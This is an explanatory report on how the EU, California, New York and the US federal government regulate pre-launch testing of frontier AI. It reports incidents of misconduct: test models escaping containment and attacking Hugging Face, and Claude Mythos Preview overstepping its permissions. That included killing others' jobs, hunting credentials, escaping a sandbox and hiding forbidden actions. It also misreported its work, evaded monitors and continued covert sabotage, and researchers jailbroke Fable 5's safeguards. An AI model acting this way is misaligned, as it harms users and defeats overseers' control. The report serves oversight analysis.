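Anthropic could loosen its policy in February 2026 because it had written the policy itself, but by then governments had begun to set their own rules. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice must finish assessing a new model's risks before launch. California and New York mainly require companies to obey their own safety frameworks and to publish, by launch day, what they have done. The US federal government relies on voluntary programmes and has not published the one that deals most directly with testing.

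### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts special duties on companies whose general-purpose AI (GPAI) models carry "systemic risk", which roughly means the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out one way to meet those duties, and signing it is voluntary. The experts who chaired the drafting of its safety chapter expected the duties to apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

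A signatory must carry out a full risk assessment before it places a model on the European market. It identifies the risks, analyses them by testing the model, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it must add protections and repeat the assessment. It may release the model only once it has judged the risks acceptable, so it must finish testing first.

The company makes that judgement itself, but the Code requires it to define risk levels, including at least one that the model has not reached, and to leave a safety margin in case elicitation is weak or safeguards fail. Anthropic reasoned similarly when it released Claude Opus 4.

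The Code is less strict about how long testing should take. An appendix in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires companies to give evaluation teams enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. It gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods. The example covers both internal and outside testers, and a company could defend a shorter period for a familiar test on a slightly improved model. AEF-1, a testing standard that miclchen quotes, uses the same figure but applies it to "substantially novel systems". AISI's three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 would be hard to defend under either text, unless other outside testers had much longer.

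Signatories must use independent outside testers, with two exceptions. One applies when a company searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but finds nobody qualified. The company must then treat the missing tests as extra uncertainty about the model.

The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the company has already assessed. The new model may score at most slightly higher on benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities, and the company must not know of any difference in the new model's safeguards that would materially raise the risk. OpenAI's argument for exempting GPT-4.1 from a safety report would not have met this standard, because it did not address safeguards.

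The company must send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time the model goes on the market. It may send the report up to 15 business days late, but only if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company provides an interim report "without delay". The interim report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable and how it decided to proceed, but it can leave the detailed test results for the full version. The regulator may therefore have the company's conclusion for about three weeks before it receives the evidence. The extension applies only to the report, and the company must still do the assessment before launch.

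If a company deliberately makes a material change to a model after launch, it must finish a new assessment and update the report before releasing the change. The Code's examples of such changes include more tools, further training and an "increase in inference compute" (the computing a model uses while it answers). A Pro version fits the last example quite well, so a signatory that wanted to rely on tests of the ordinary model would need to show that the extra computing made no material difference.

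The AI Office receives the report unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions, along with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It does not approve launches, and because the report can arrive on launch day, it may learn of a bad decision only after the public has the model. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, the AI Office could begin enforcing the rules in 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones. The chairs thought its AI safety unit had excellent people but too few of them, and wanted it to grow to 100 staff.

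After launch, signatories must also give outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. A company normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days, which is a big improvement on contracts that let a company refuse permission to publish. Companies themselves need to publish only summaries, and only where these are necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

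### California's SB 53

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties are in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. A developer must publish a transparency report before or "concurrently with" deploying a new frontier model. In it, large developers (those with annual revenues above $500 million) must also summarise the catastrophic-risk assessments they carried out under their own safety frameworks, the results, and how much outsiders took part. A system card can serve as the report.

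This rule addresses the main problem in the 2025 launches of deep research, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. A large developer would now break the law if it released a new frontier model and published the safety report weeks later.

SB 53 does not list any tests that a company must run, say how long they should take, or require outside testers. A company must summarise the assessments it has conducted, but the law does not expressly require it to mention any that are still running. It could therefore release a model before testing is finished and report only the completed assessments.

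The law can require completed tests indirectly, because a large developer must "comply with" its published framework. If the developer promises there to finish testing before launch, as Anthropic did for notably more capable models in version 2.2 of its policy, breaking the promise is illegal. Without such a promise, the developer need not finish testing before it launches. This creates a bad incentive, because a firm commitment carries more legal risk than a vague one.

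Companies can also change their frameworks, and have 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it. The text therefore appears to let a company loosen a rule, launch a model and disclose the change afterwards. Each framework must also explain how the company decides that a model is "substantially modified" enough to need a new report, which leaves much of the decision about Pro versions to the developer.

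California's legislature knew it was passing a weak law. An analysis for the State Assembly called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" focused on transparency. According to an Assembly analysis, SB 1047, a bill that failed in 2024, would have required risk assessments and reasonable safeguards before release, subject to outside audits. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The findings in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledge that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care".

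### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

Days after OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that the launch broke the new law. The group said that because the model was rated High for cybersecurity, OpenAI's framework required special safeguards to stop it from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before the launch, according to the group.

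In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI said it needed these safeguards only if a model combined high hacking ability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had completed its full testing process and had shown no such autonomy. It admitted that its framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify it in the model's safety report.

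The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't be sure the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced model had topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It added that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the launch. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, didn't think the rule was unclear.

The complaint is fairly persuasive on autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it and was relying on substitute tests and expert judgement. It did not explain why this uncertainty should lead to fewer safeguards, when similar uncertainty about hacking had led it to apply the High rating. An outsider can't easily say who is right about the wording, and Stelling and colleagues found the same problem in companies' frameworks generally.

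SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about compliance, except those a company made reasonably and in good faith. OpenAI's claim of ambiguity might help it qualify for this exception, but the exception does not cover the separate duty to comply with the framework.

The complaint has had no publicly known outcome. In February, California's attorney general, who enforces the law, would not confirm or deny an investigation. In September, the Midas Project made a second allegation against OpenAI, over its Astra models. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported the group's claim that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control. This second allegation should be easier to settle, because anyone can check whether a company has published a document.

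### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed a final, amended version on 27 March 2026, which brought it closer to California's law. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and made available in New York. Under the amended text, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework.

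As in California, a company must therefore complete particular tests before launch only if its own framework requires them. Earlier drafts included outside audits, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version dropped them. The law keeps a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, while California usually allows 15 days.

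New York may prove better at checking. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) describes a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services with the power to make detailed rules. A specialist regulator could learn to read system cards critically and ask for what is missing. It is too early to know whether the office will do this, or whether its powers would let it set minimum testing times.

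### Voluntary programmes in Washington

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. The framework would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice because within two weeks of the order the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

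The government completed the framework by its August deadline. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the framework's tests as checking, before wider release, whether a model can carry out cyberattacks. That description did not include biological weapons or misalignment. On 10 September CBS News reported that the White House had still not published the framework, and in early November the administration was refusing to release information about it.

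The secrecy makes the programme hard to assess. "Up to 30 days" sets a maximum, so a company might satisfy it with two days. Outsiders can't tell whether the framework has a minimum, whether companies must wait for results, or what happens if a test goes badly. Some secrecy about the hacking tasks is sensible, because a developer could train a model on them, but publishing a timetable wouldn't reveal the tasks.

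In late September the administration added a voluntary accord with leading AI companies, under which Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing". Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Neither deadline requires a company to complete a test before launching a model. The auditors could still be useful if they compare the dates of tests with the dates of launches.

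CAISI, the government's own testing centre, is the body best placed to check any of this. It was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, found in November that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Congress had been asking since August why the centre's reports on models had stopped. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

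Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear that politics or industry interests will soften the findings, while others think the change could bring the centre more influence and money. That may prove right, but customers and outside researchers can't use unpublished results to judge whether a company launched too early. The administration has also not explained how it will monitor the accord.

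Britain has no comparable law. AISI depends on companies' cooperation, and its access to new models was in dispute in the second half of 2026.

### A launch two weeks after the model is ready

Suppose a large developer has a new frontier model ready on Monday 1 March 2027. That day it starts a three-week trial of whether the model helps people plan a biological attack. It launches the model in Europe, California and New York on 15 March, while the trial is still running. New York's law will be in force by then, and the company has signed the European Code and takes part in the federal programmes.

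| Rule | What the company must have done by 15 March | What can come later | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Full risk assessment, with outside tests unless an exception applies | The full report, until early April, if the AI Office accepts the delay | AI Office, and outside evaluators after launch |
| SB 53 | Published a report, and completed any tests its own framework requires before launch | Other tests | California's attorney general |
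| RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | Other tests | New office in New York's financial regulator |
| Federal testing framework | Nothing compulsory | Unknown, because the text is secret | Federal officials, in private |
| September accord | Formed a safety team and hired an auditor | No known deadline for tests | The auditor, with federal monitoring unspecified |

Under the European Code, the company can't launch on 15 March if it needs the trial's result to judge the risks acceptable. It could launch if it assumed a bad result and showed that its safeguards were strong enough even then, much as Anthropic did with Opus 4. The timetable is also a problem, because outside testers who receive the model on 1 March get ten working days before launch, half the period in the Code's example. To allow twenty, the company would have to give them an earlier checkpoint in mid-February and then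 confirm that the final model was not materially different.

In California and New York, the company can launch during the trial unless its framework requires the result first. Its transparency report would have to summarise the assessments it had done. The company could leave out the unfinished trial, but it could not truthfully state that all its biology testing was complete. If it left the trial out and the result on 22 March was bad, the public would not have learned from either state's report that a result was pending.

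The full 30 days of federal access would have had to begin on 13 February, more than two weeks before the model was ready. The company could offer an earlier checkpoint or give the government only the last two weeks. Either seems acceptable, because the programme is voluntary and its only known time limit is a maximum.

### Testing that causes harm before launch

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models undergoing cybersecurity tests escaped the company's research environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, apparently looking for answers to the test. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026), the incident triggered none of SB 53's disclosure or enforcement rules, and OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily.

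OpenAI then asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This would close a gap, but the proposal is narrow and would not cover, for example, a model that sabotaged research inside its developer's own systems.

SB 53 already covers internal use to a limited extent. It requires large developers to send the state's emergency agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses, so a model could be in use for weeks before the agency hears about it.

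The European Code starts earlier, requiring signatories to run lighter tests throughout a model's life and allowing them to continue developing it only while the risks are acceptable. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) suggests that a company could run these tests after each later phase of training, before new teams get access to the model, and before it gets new tools. The Code also gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model.

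California sued OpenAI on 16 November under the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed protections from models during experiments and, in the weeks before the attack, missed signs that its agents had escaped. The alleged failure to notice the escape is more damaging, because testers often have good reason to remove protections. The state also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI has acknowledged that its models bypassed their controls in July, and said it was isolating its tests more strictly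 and adding monitoring.

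## Claude Mythos Preview: internal use before testing was complete, February to April 2026

Most of these rules take effect when a company launches a model, but by then its own staff may have been using the model for weeks. The best-documented case is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review, and announced the model on 7 April. During those six weeks the model did several alarming things that had not shown up in the review, and Anthropic later described them in detail.

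### Why internal use is a release

AI companies give their models work that few customers would. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for research, model training and security, sometimes with little human involvement. A model with that access can affect the systems Anthropic uses to build and test its next models, even before anyone outside the company has heard of the model.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on the day of the announcement, lists six ways a misaligned model could cause serious harm. The model could do poor work on safety research, either constantly in small ways or in a few important experiments. It could leave weaknesses in code for a later model to exploit, or corrupt its successor's training data. It could also copy its weights to an outside server, or start an unmonitored copy of itself on Anthropic's computers.

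Anthropic considered serious harm from any of these risks very unlikely, mainly because it had seen no sign that the model would try to cause it. Mythos Preview had the opportunity to do most of the things on the list, so Anthropic could not rely on lack of access. Some of the other defences were weak, including, by Anthropic's own rating, three of the four mitigating factors against an unmonitored copy.

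### The 24-hour review

Anthropic had allowed internal use of earlier models as soon as it judged a checkpoint ready, based on tests it ran during training. Those checkpoints could go straight into coding tools with an "auto mode", in which the model acts without a person approving each step. Mythos Preview improved so much during training that Anthropic added a 24-hour stage in which only a small group of testers could use the model. During that stage, Anthropic kept it out of Claude Code and its other agentic tools, in which a model acts on a computer by itself.

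Staff from the alignment, interpretability and security teams ran about a dozen quick checks in parallel. (Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model.) Anthropic describes most of them in the system card:

- An automated audit, in which another model plays the user and tries to provoke bad behaviour. The team also ran it with the model's internal signs of recognising a test suppressed.
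- Tests of whether the model could evade safeguards, and whether it was underperforming on purpose in dangerous-capability evaluations.
- A measurement of how much it could work out without writing down its reasoning.
- A replay of a week of real prompts from Anthropic's internal coding agents.
- A review of its recent behaviour in training.
- Attempts by security specialists to get it to steal model weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys.

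The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The model had refused to help steal weights or keys, even under pressure. Research leaders reviewed the recommendation, and Anthropic lifted the block.

The review also found that the model was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. It sometimes claimed to have completed steps that it had made up, and in difficult mathematics it sometimes submitted proofs that it knew were wrong. These findings were reasons for caution, but they gave little indication of how the model would behave on a long task with a network connection.

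### What the review missed

Anthropic later recorded a few dozen significant incidents from internal use, nearly all involving early versions of the model. When a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation job, the model shut down every similar job on the server, including other people's, despite a warning to be careful. It also posted internal technical material on a public website against the user's wishes. In several cases it searched for login credentials and accessed resources that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. In rare cases it did something it appeared to recognise as forbidden and then tried to hide what it had done.

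In one test, a simulated user told the model to try to break out of a secured computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. It did both, then, without being asked, published details of its method on several obscure public websites. The researcher learned of the escape from an unexpected email. The model did not reach its own weights or any of Anthropic's internal systems.

Anthropic is fairly confident that the model did all of this because it was reckless in finishing assigned tasks, not because it had a hidden goal. That is reassuring about the model's motives, but the people whose jobs it shut down still lost their work.

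Anthropic acknowledged that it was "not aware of the level of risk" when it first deployed these versions internally. In a later retrospective, it said that the 24-hour window had not caught the most concerning behaviours, which emerged only in monitored internal use. It gave three reasons:

- The automated auditor has trouble faking very long work sessions, and many of the worst behaviours are so rare that testers need a large number of transcripts to see one.
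- Keeping the model to a small group meant that it met fewer kinds of task than it would in wide use.
- With only a day, testers concentrated on the most blatant failures.

Only the last of these is mainly about time. Anthropic could have run the same auditor for a month and still not reproduced a long session on a networked computer. Anthropic plans to repeat the review for future models, rehearse it on earlier checkpoints, and run more tests inside the real coding tools.

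During training, the model had also tried to get around network restrictions to download something that would help it cheat on the task. It tried this in about one episode in 2,000 and succeeded in about one episode in 10,000. Anthropic knew about the cheating but was unsure how it would carry over to real work.

### Errors found late

Anthropic also said it had discovered oversights late in its evaluation process. These had put it at risk of underestimating its models' abilities and relying too much on monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Two errors in its documents fit this description.

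The first was a bug that, during tests of AI research ability, limited some models to a fifth of the text they could handle at once, which could make them score too low. Anthropic reran the tests for Claude Opus 4.6, its previous best model, and reached the same conclusions.

The second error is harder to correct. In about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, the software that assigned rewards could see the model's private reasoning. Anthropic tries to prevent this because a model rewarded partly for its reasoning may learn to write reasoning that looks good, which makes the reasoning less useful for monitoring. Anthropic does not know whether the error had that effect. In one set of tests, Mythos Preview completed hidden tasks unnoticed in about 3.8% of the cases where it reasoned at length, compared with almost none for earlier models. But the error also affected Opus 4.6, so it can't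 easily explain why the two models differ.

Anthropic did not think these errors posed a significant risk with a model of this ability, but said the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

### How many runs it takes to see a rare behaviour

Anthropic's point about rare behaviours follows from the same formula that explains why Pro versions can score higher. If a behaviour has probability p on each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent runs is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For that chance to reach 95%, n must be roughly 3/p, so detecting a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs would take about 30,000 runs.

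| Number of runs | Chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 behaviour | Chance of seeing a 2-in-a-million behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 2% |
| 30,000 | 95% | 6% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 18% |
| 1.5 million | Practically certain | 95% |

According to the system card, Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in less than 0.01% of the model's outputs, and clearly dishonest behaviour in less than 0.0002%. If the true rates are well below these limits, testers would need even more runs than the table suggests.

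By the same formula, if a behaviour doesn't appear in 100,000 runs, a tester can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about 3 in 100,000. Over its assessment of Mythos Preview, which lasted far longer than a day, Anthropic generated tens or hundreds of thousands of targeted test transcripts. That is enough to find the more common of these two behaviours but probably not the rarer one.

The calculation rests on three assumptions, none of which fully holds. The first is that someone recognises the behaviour every time it occurs. If a monitor catches only 70% of cases, the number of runs needed rises from 30,000 to about 43,000. Missed cases also mean that the true rates could be higher than those Anthropic measured.

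It also treats one test run as equivalent to one output in real use. A long session contains many outputs, so one long run may be equivalent to hundreds of short ones.

The most important assumption is that the behaviour is as common in tests as in use. If it appears only after hours of work on a networked computer, a million short conversations may never produce it. Testers can look for it more efficiently by recreating the conditions in which it occurs. Anthropic found that the model most often tried to get around restrictions when it lacked access it needed, or when a bug or outage blocked its task. If the rate in those situations were 1 in 100, a figure chosen only for illustration, about 300 well-designed runs would probably be enough to observe the behaviour. Choosing better tests can therefore help far more than extending the testing period. Anthropic has since added tests aimed at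 destructive actions.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available. Instead, it offered the model to organisations that maintain important software, for use only in cybersecurity, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The programme's launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and JPMorganChase, according to gentic.news, and Anthropic gave access to about 40 other organisations.

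The main reason was the model's skill at hacking. Without help, it could find previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write working attacks on them. It was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert more than ten hours. That network had weak defences, and the model failed in a simulation of industrial control systems. But its results were still improving when the testers reached their computing limit, so the testers considered the results a lower bound.

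An attacker could use the same skills. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that over 99% of the vulnerabilities the model had found were still unpatched on the day of the announcement, so giving defenders a head start made sense. This resembles the "responsible disclosure" that OpenAI had in mind for GPT-2, although in that case there were no specific flaws for defenders to fix.

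Anthropic imposed the restriction voluntarily, stating that its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it had rewritten in February, did not require it. The safeguards also depended heavily on who the users were. Anthropic monitored partners for misuse but did not block their requests, to avoid obstructing their defensive work. It planned to block the most dangerous kinds of request in a general release of a similar model.

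Although few people could use the model, Anthropic published a full system card on the same day. METR and Epoch AI had tested the model before the announcement. One outside evaluation of whether the model could automate AI research was "severely time constrained", and the testers thought this was partly why the model failed to complete the task. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026), Verma and Tkeshelashvili report that the UK's AISI did not find the model starting sabotage by itself. But when AISI placed it partway through an act of sabotage, it continued about twice as often as earlier models, usually covertly.

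The restriction did less to address the model's recklessness. Anthropic urged partners not to use Mythos Preview where a reckless action could cause harm that was hard to reverse. It had also given the earlier versions, which had behaved worse, to some outside pilot users. The pilot users reported no serious incidents, but the group was small.

### Should the February risk report have covered the model?

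Anthropic's rewritten policy took effect on 24 February, the day staff got Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), the first under that policy, alongside it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes the report's conclusion on automated research as applying to Opus 4.6 and less capable models, which excludes the much stronger model that staff were starting to use.

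Under the policy, a Risk Report must cover an internal model once Anthropic determines that it could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Mythos Preview arguably belonged in the report because Anthropic already suspected that it could pose such risks. Anthropic had created the 24-hour review because it was worried about what such a model might do to its systems. But a suspicion is not a determination, and the review had just found few problems. It would also be unreasonable to expect a finished analysis of a model on its first day of use. Still, Anthropic could have mentioned that a more capable model was about to enter internal use, so that readers would know how soon the report might be out of date.

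Under the policy, Anthropic has 30 days from that determination to publish a discussion of such a model. It published one on 7 April, 42 days after internal use began. *Anthropic did not publish a risk discussion of Mythos*, a post on LessWrong, calculates that Anthropic would have been about two weeks late if it had made the determination on the first day of internal use. Anthropic complied if it made the determination on or after 8 March, or if it never considered the risk "significant".

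The policy does not define "significant" precisely or set a deadline for the determination. Anthropic concluded in April that the risk from misalignment was "very low, but higher than for previous models", which can support either reading. The post describes a breach of the 30-day rule as uncertain, and the evidence does not support a much firmer conclusion. The missing deadline is the more serious problem, because a company that takes longer to assess a model also gets longer to publish.

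The post makes a stronger accusation about the launch partners' early access. The policy allows no such delay when Anthropic "publicly" deploys a significantly more capable model, yet Anthropic's announcement said that many partners had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks. Anthropic cited this rule in the system card as a reason for publishing its analysis, which suggests that it considered the restricted release public. If so, the post argues, the partners' earlier access should also have counted as public deployment.

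One commenter replied that "public" naturally means available to ordinary people, and that Anthropic may simply have copied the passage from an earlier card. That is the better reading of the word, but it means that the policy, which had rules for internal use and for a general launch, had no clear rule for giving a model to dozens of companies that run much of the internet.

### The case for learning from internal use, and its limits

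Internal use revealed what the tests had missed. Verma and Tkeshelashvili conclude that testing before deployment is still necessary but can't be the main means of control. They want companies to rely more on staged deployment, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated decisions about whether to continue.

Two other results from Anthropic support them. In about 29% of the transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests, Mythos Preview appeared to consider privately whether it was being tested, a problem that doesn't arise when the work is real. Anthropic also gave its auditors a model it had trained to misbehave only after repeated use with the same memory file. The audit missed the problem, but Anthropic's monitoring of internal use could detect it.

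Anthropic also used what it learned to add training exercises that penalised the model for exceeding its permissions or causing damage. It saw no incidents of the same severity in the final version. Partners who received that version benefited from the earlier failures on Anthropic's computers.

Starting internal use sooner also had commercial value. In a staff survey, technical employees estimated on average that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without any AI. The company would have lost some of that gain with every extra week of testing.

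But the monitoring had serious limits. It was mostly done after the fact, so it could help staff reverse damage but not prevent it. It covered most agentic use but only samples of some other traffic, and there were simple ways to disable it. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking the system and found one strategy that it almost never detected. In two incidents where the model accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, the first stage of the monitoring flagged the problem, but the system did not alert a researcher.

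Later events made these limits look more important. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. All of those incidents occurred in a type of traffic in which Anthropic sampled only 0.2% of exchanges, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

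Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubted that Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour. He pointed out that its models had been given unintended internet access 141,006 times in one evaluation, and had hacked real websites in three cases, before a retrospective review brought this to light. The same August report described a stronger model, "Model 2", that Anthropic was using internally and did not plan to release. For a model like that, tests that a company schedules around a public launch would never take place. (OpenAI later introduced an internal gate of its own.)

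Anthropic's decision in February was better than its previous practice, and the harm it reported was manageable. But a day of testing was a weak basis for giving such a capable model wide access to the company's systems, and staff had to deal with the results. Anthropic could have kept the model away from credentials and shared computing jobs for the first few weeks while staff used it for other work. The trial would have been less realistic, but many of the early failures would have done less damage.

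Anthropic was also lucky that Mythos Preview was usually open about what it was doing when it misbehaved, so colleagues and monitors could notice. A model that misbehaved rarely and hid it well could have gone undetected for the same six weeks.

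## Claude Fable 5: release, withdrawal and return, June and July 2026

On 9 June 2026, two months after deciding to keep Mythos Preview from the public, Anthropic released a slightly stronger model in two forms with the same weights. Claude Mythos 5, for vetted partners in Project Glasswing, came without the cybersecurity safeguards, and Claude Fable 5, for the public, came with extra ones. Three days later Anthropic shut both down worldwide. Amazon had reported that its researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards, and the US government had responded with an export-control order. Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July.

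### How Fable 5 kept the public from Mythos 5's abilities

Without its safeguards, the model is very good at hacking. In a test by Anthropic, Mythos 5 wrote a working attack on part of the Firefox browser in 88% of trials. Mythos Preview did so in 71%, and Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best public model until then, in 9%. Anthropic designed Fable 5 to give the public no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8 already did.

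A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screened all traffic. It passed anything suspicious to a separate AI model, which used the probe's result in deciding whether to block the conversation. When it blocked one in Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user got a notice. Anthropic added similar filters for biology and chemistry. It also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to look for attacks the filters had missed.

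Anthropic deliberately set the filters to block too much because, its launch post said, it wanted to release the model "both safely and quickly". This is a reasonable way to save time, since a crude filter is faster to build than a precise one and its mistakes mostly inconvenience legitimate users. On one hacking benchmark, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but took an average of 27 turns to do so.

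### What was finished on launch day

Anthropic had completed its own main tests of the model's abilities and alignment. METR had done a quick check of whether the model could automate AI research, using 38 of its hardest software tasks. METR thought the model probably could not reliably automate projects lasting several weeks. But it called its evaluation preliminary, could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities, and said a more confident answer would require more time and information.

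For a public release, the most important tests were the attempts to break the hacking safeguards. One of these was unfinished.

| Tester | What it attacked | Effort | Result by launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Fable 5 with its final safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single hacking questions, and sometimes several steps of an attack |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks, each for one task |
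| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one attack, about five on another | A working attack on Firefox and some simpler tasks |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not stated | No task completed, but inconsistent blocking of borderline requests |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed, against 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |

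These are good results overall, and no tester had found a universal jailbreak. But people in the bug bounties could not automate their attacks or go back a step after a block, as real attackers could. In addition, most of the outside testers worked on Opus 4.8. Anthropic trains a separate probe for each model, so those results carry over imperfectly to Fable 5.

AISI described its findings as "interim results from a compressed testing window" and said its work was continuing at the time of release. Anthropic called robustness testing essential to showing that Fable 5 was safe enough for the public, so this was a concurrent release. Anthropic disclosed the unfinished testing in the system card, which is more than most companies had done in similar cases.

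AISI's result was also close to the limit of what Anthropic considered acceptable. The company expected its filters to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and AISI had made partial progress in less than three days. Another outside partner had tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks and got no harmful answers. The difference suggests that tests using known attacks are a poor guide to what skilled people can do with a new system. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4.5 had the same weakness.

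### From Amazon to the Commerce Department

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had researchers testing Fable 5 within days of the launch. They got the model to identify security flaws in software, which the filters should have prevented, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon told Anthropic what they had found.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak, but added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading company's models.

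The next day officials told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. According to a source close to the company, the officials gave it 90 minutes. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, and by 10 p.m. Anthropic had taken both models offline.

Amazon's report may have triggered the order without being its only cause. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had also upset officials by adding about 50 organisations to those with access to Mythos, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the government had based the order on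 its own assessment of the risks, not on a phone call.

Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model or providing it to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The order therefore covered foreign customers living in America and Anthropic's foreign employees. It took effect immediately, and breaking it could bring criminal penalties. The order did not restrict American users, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

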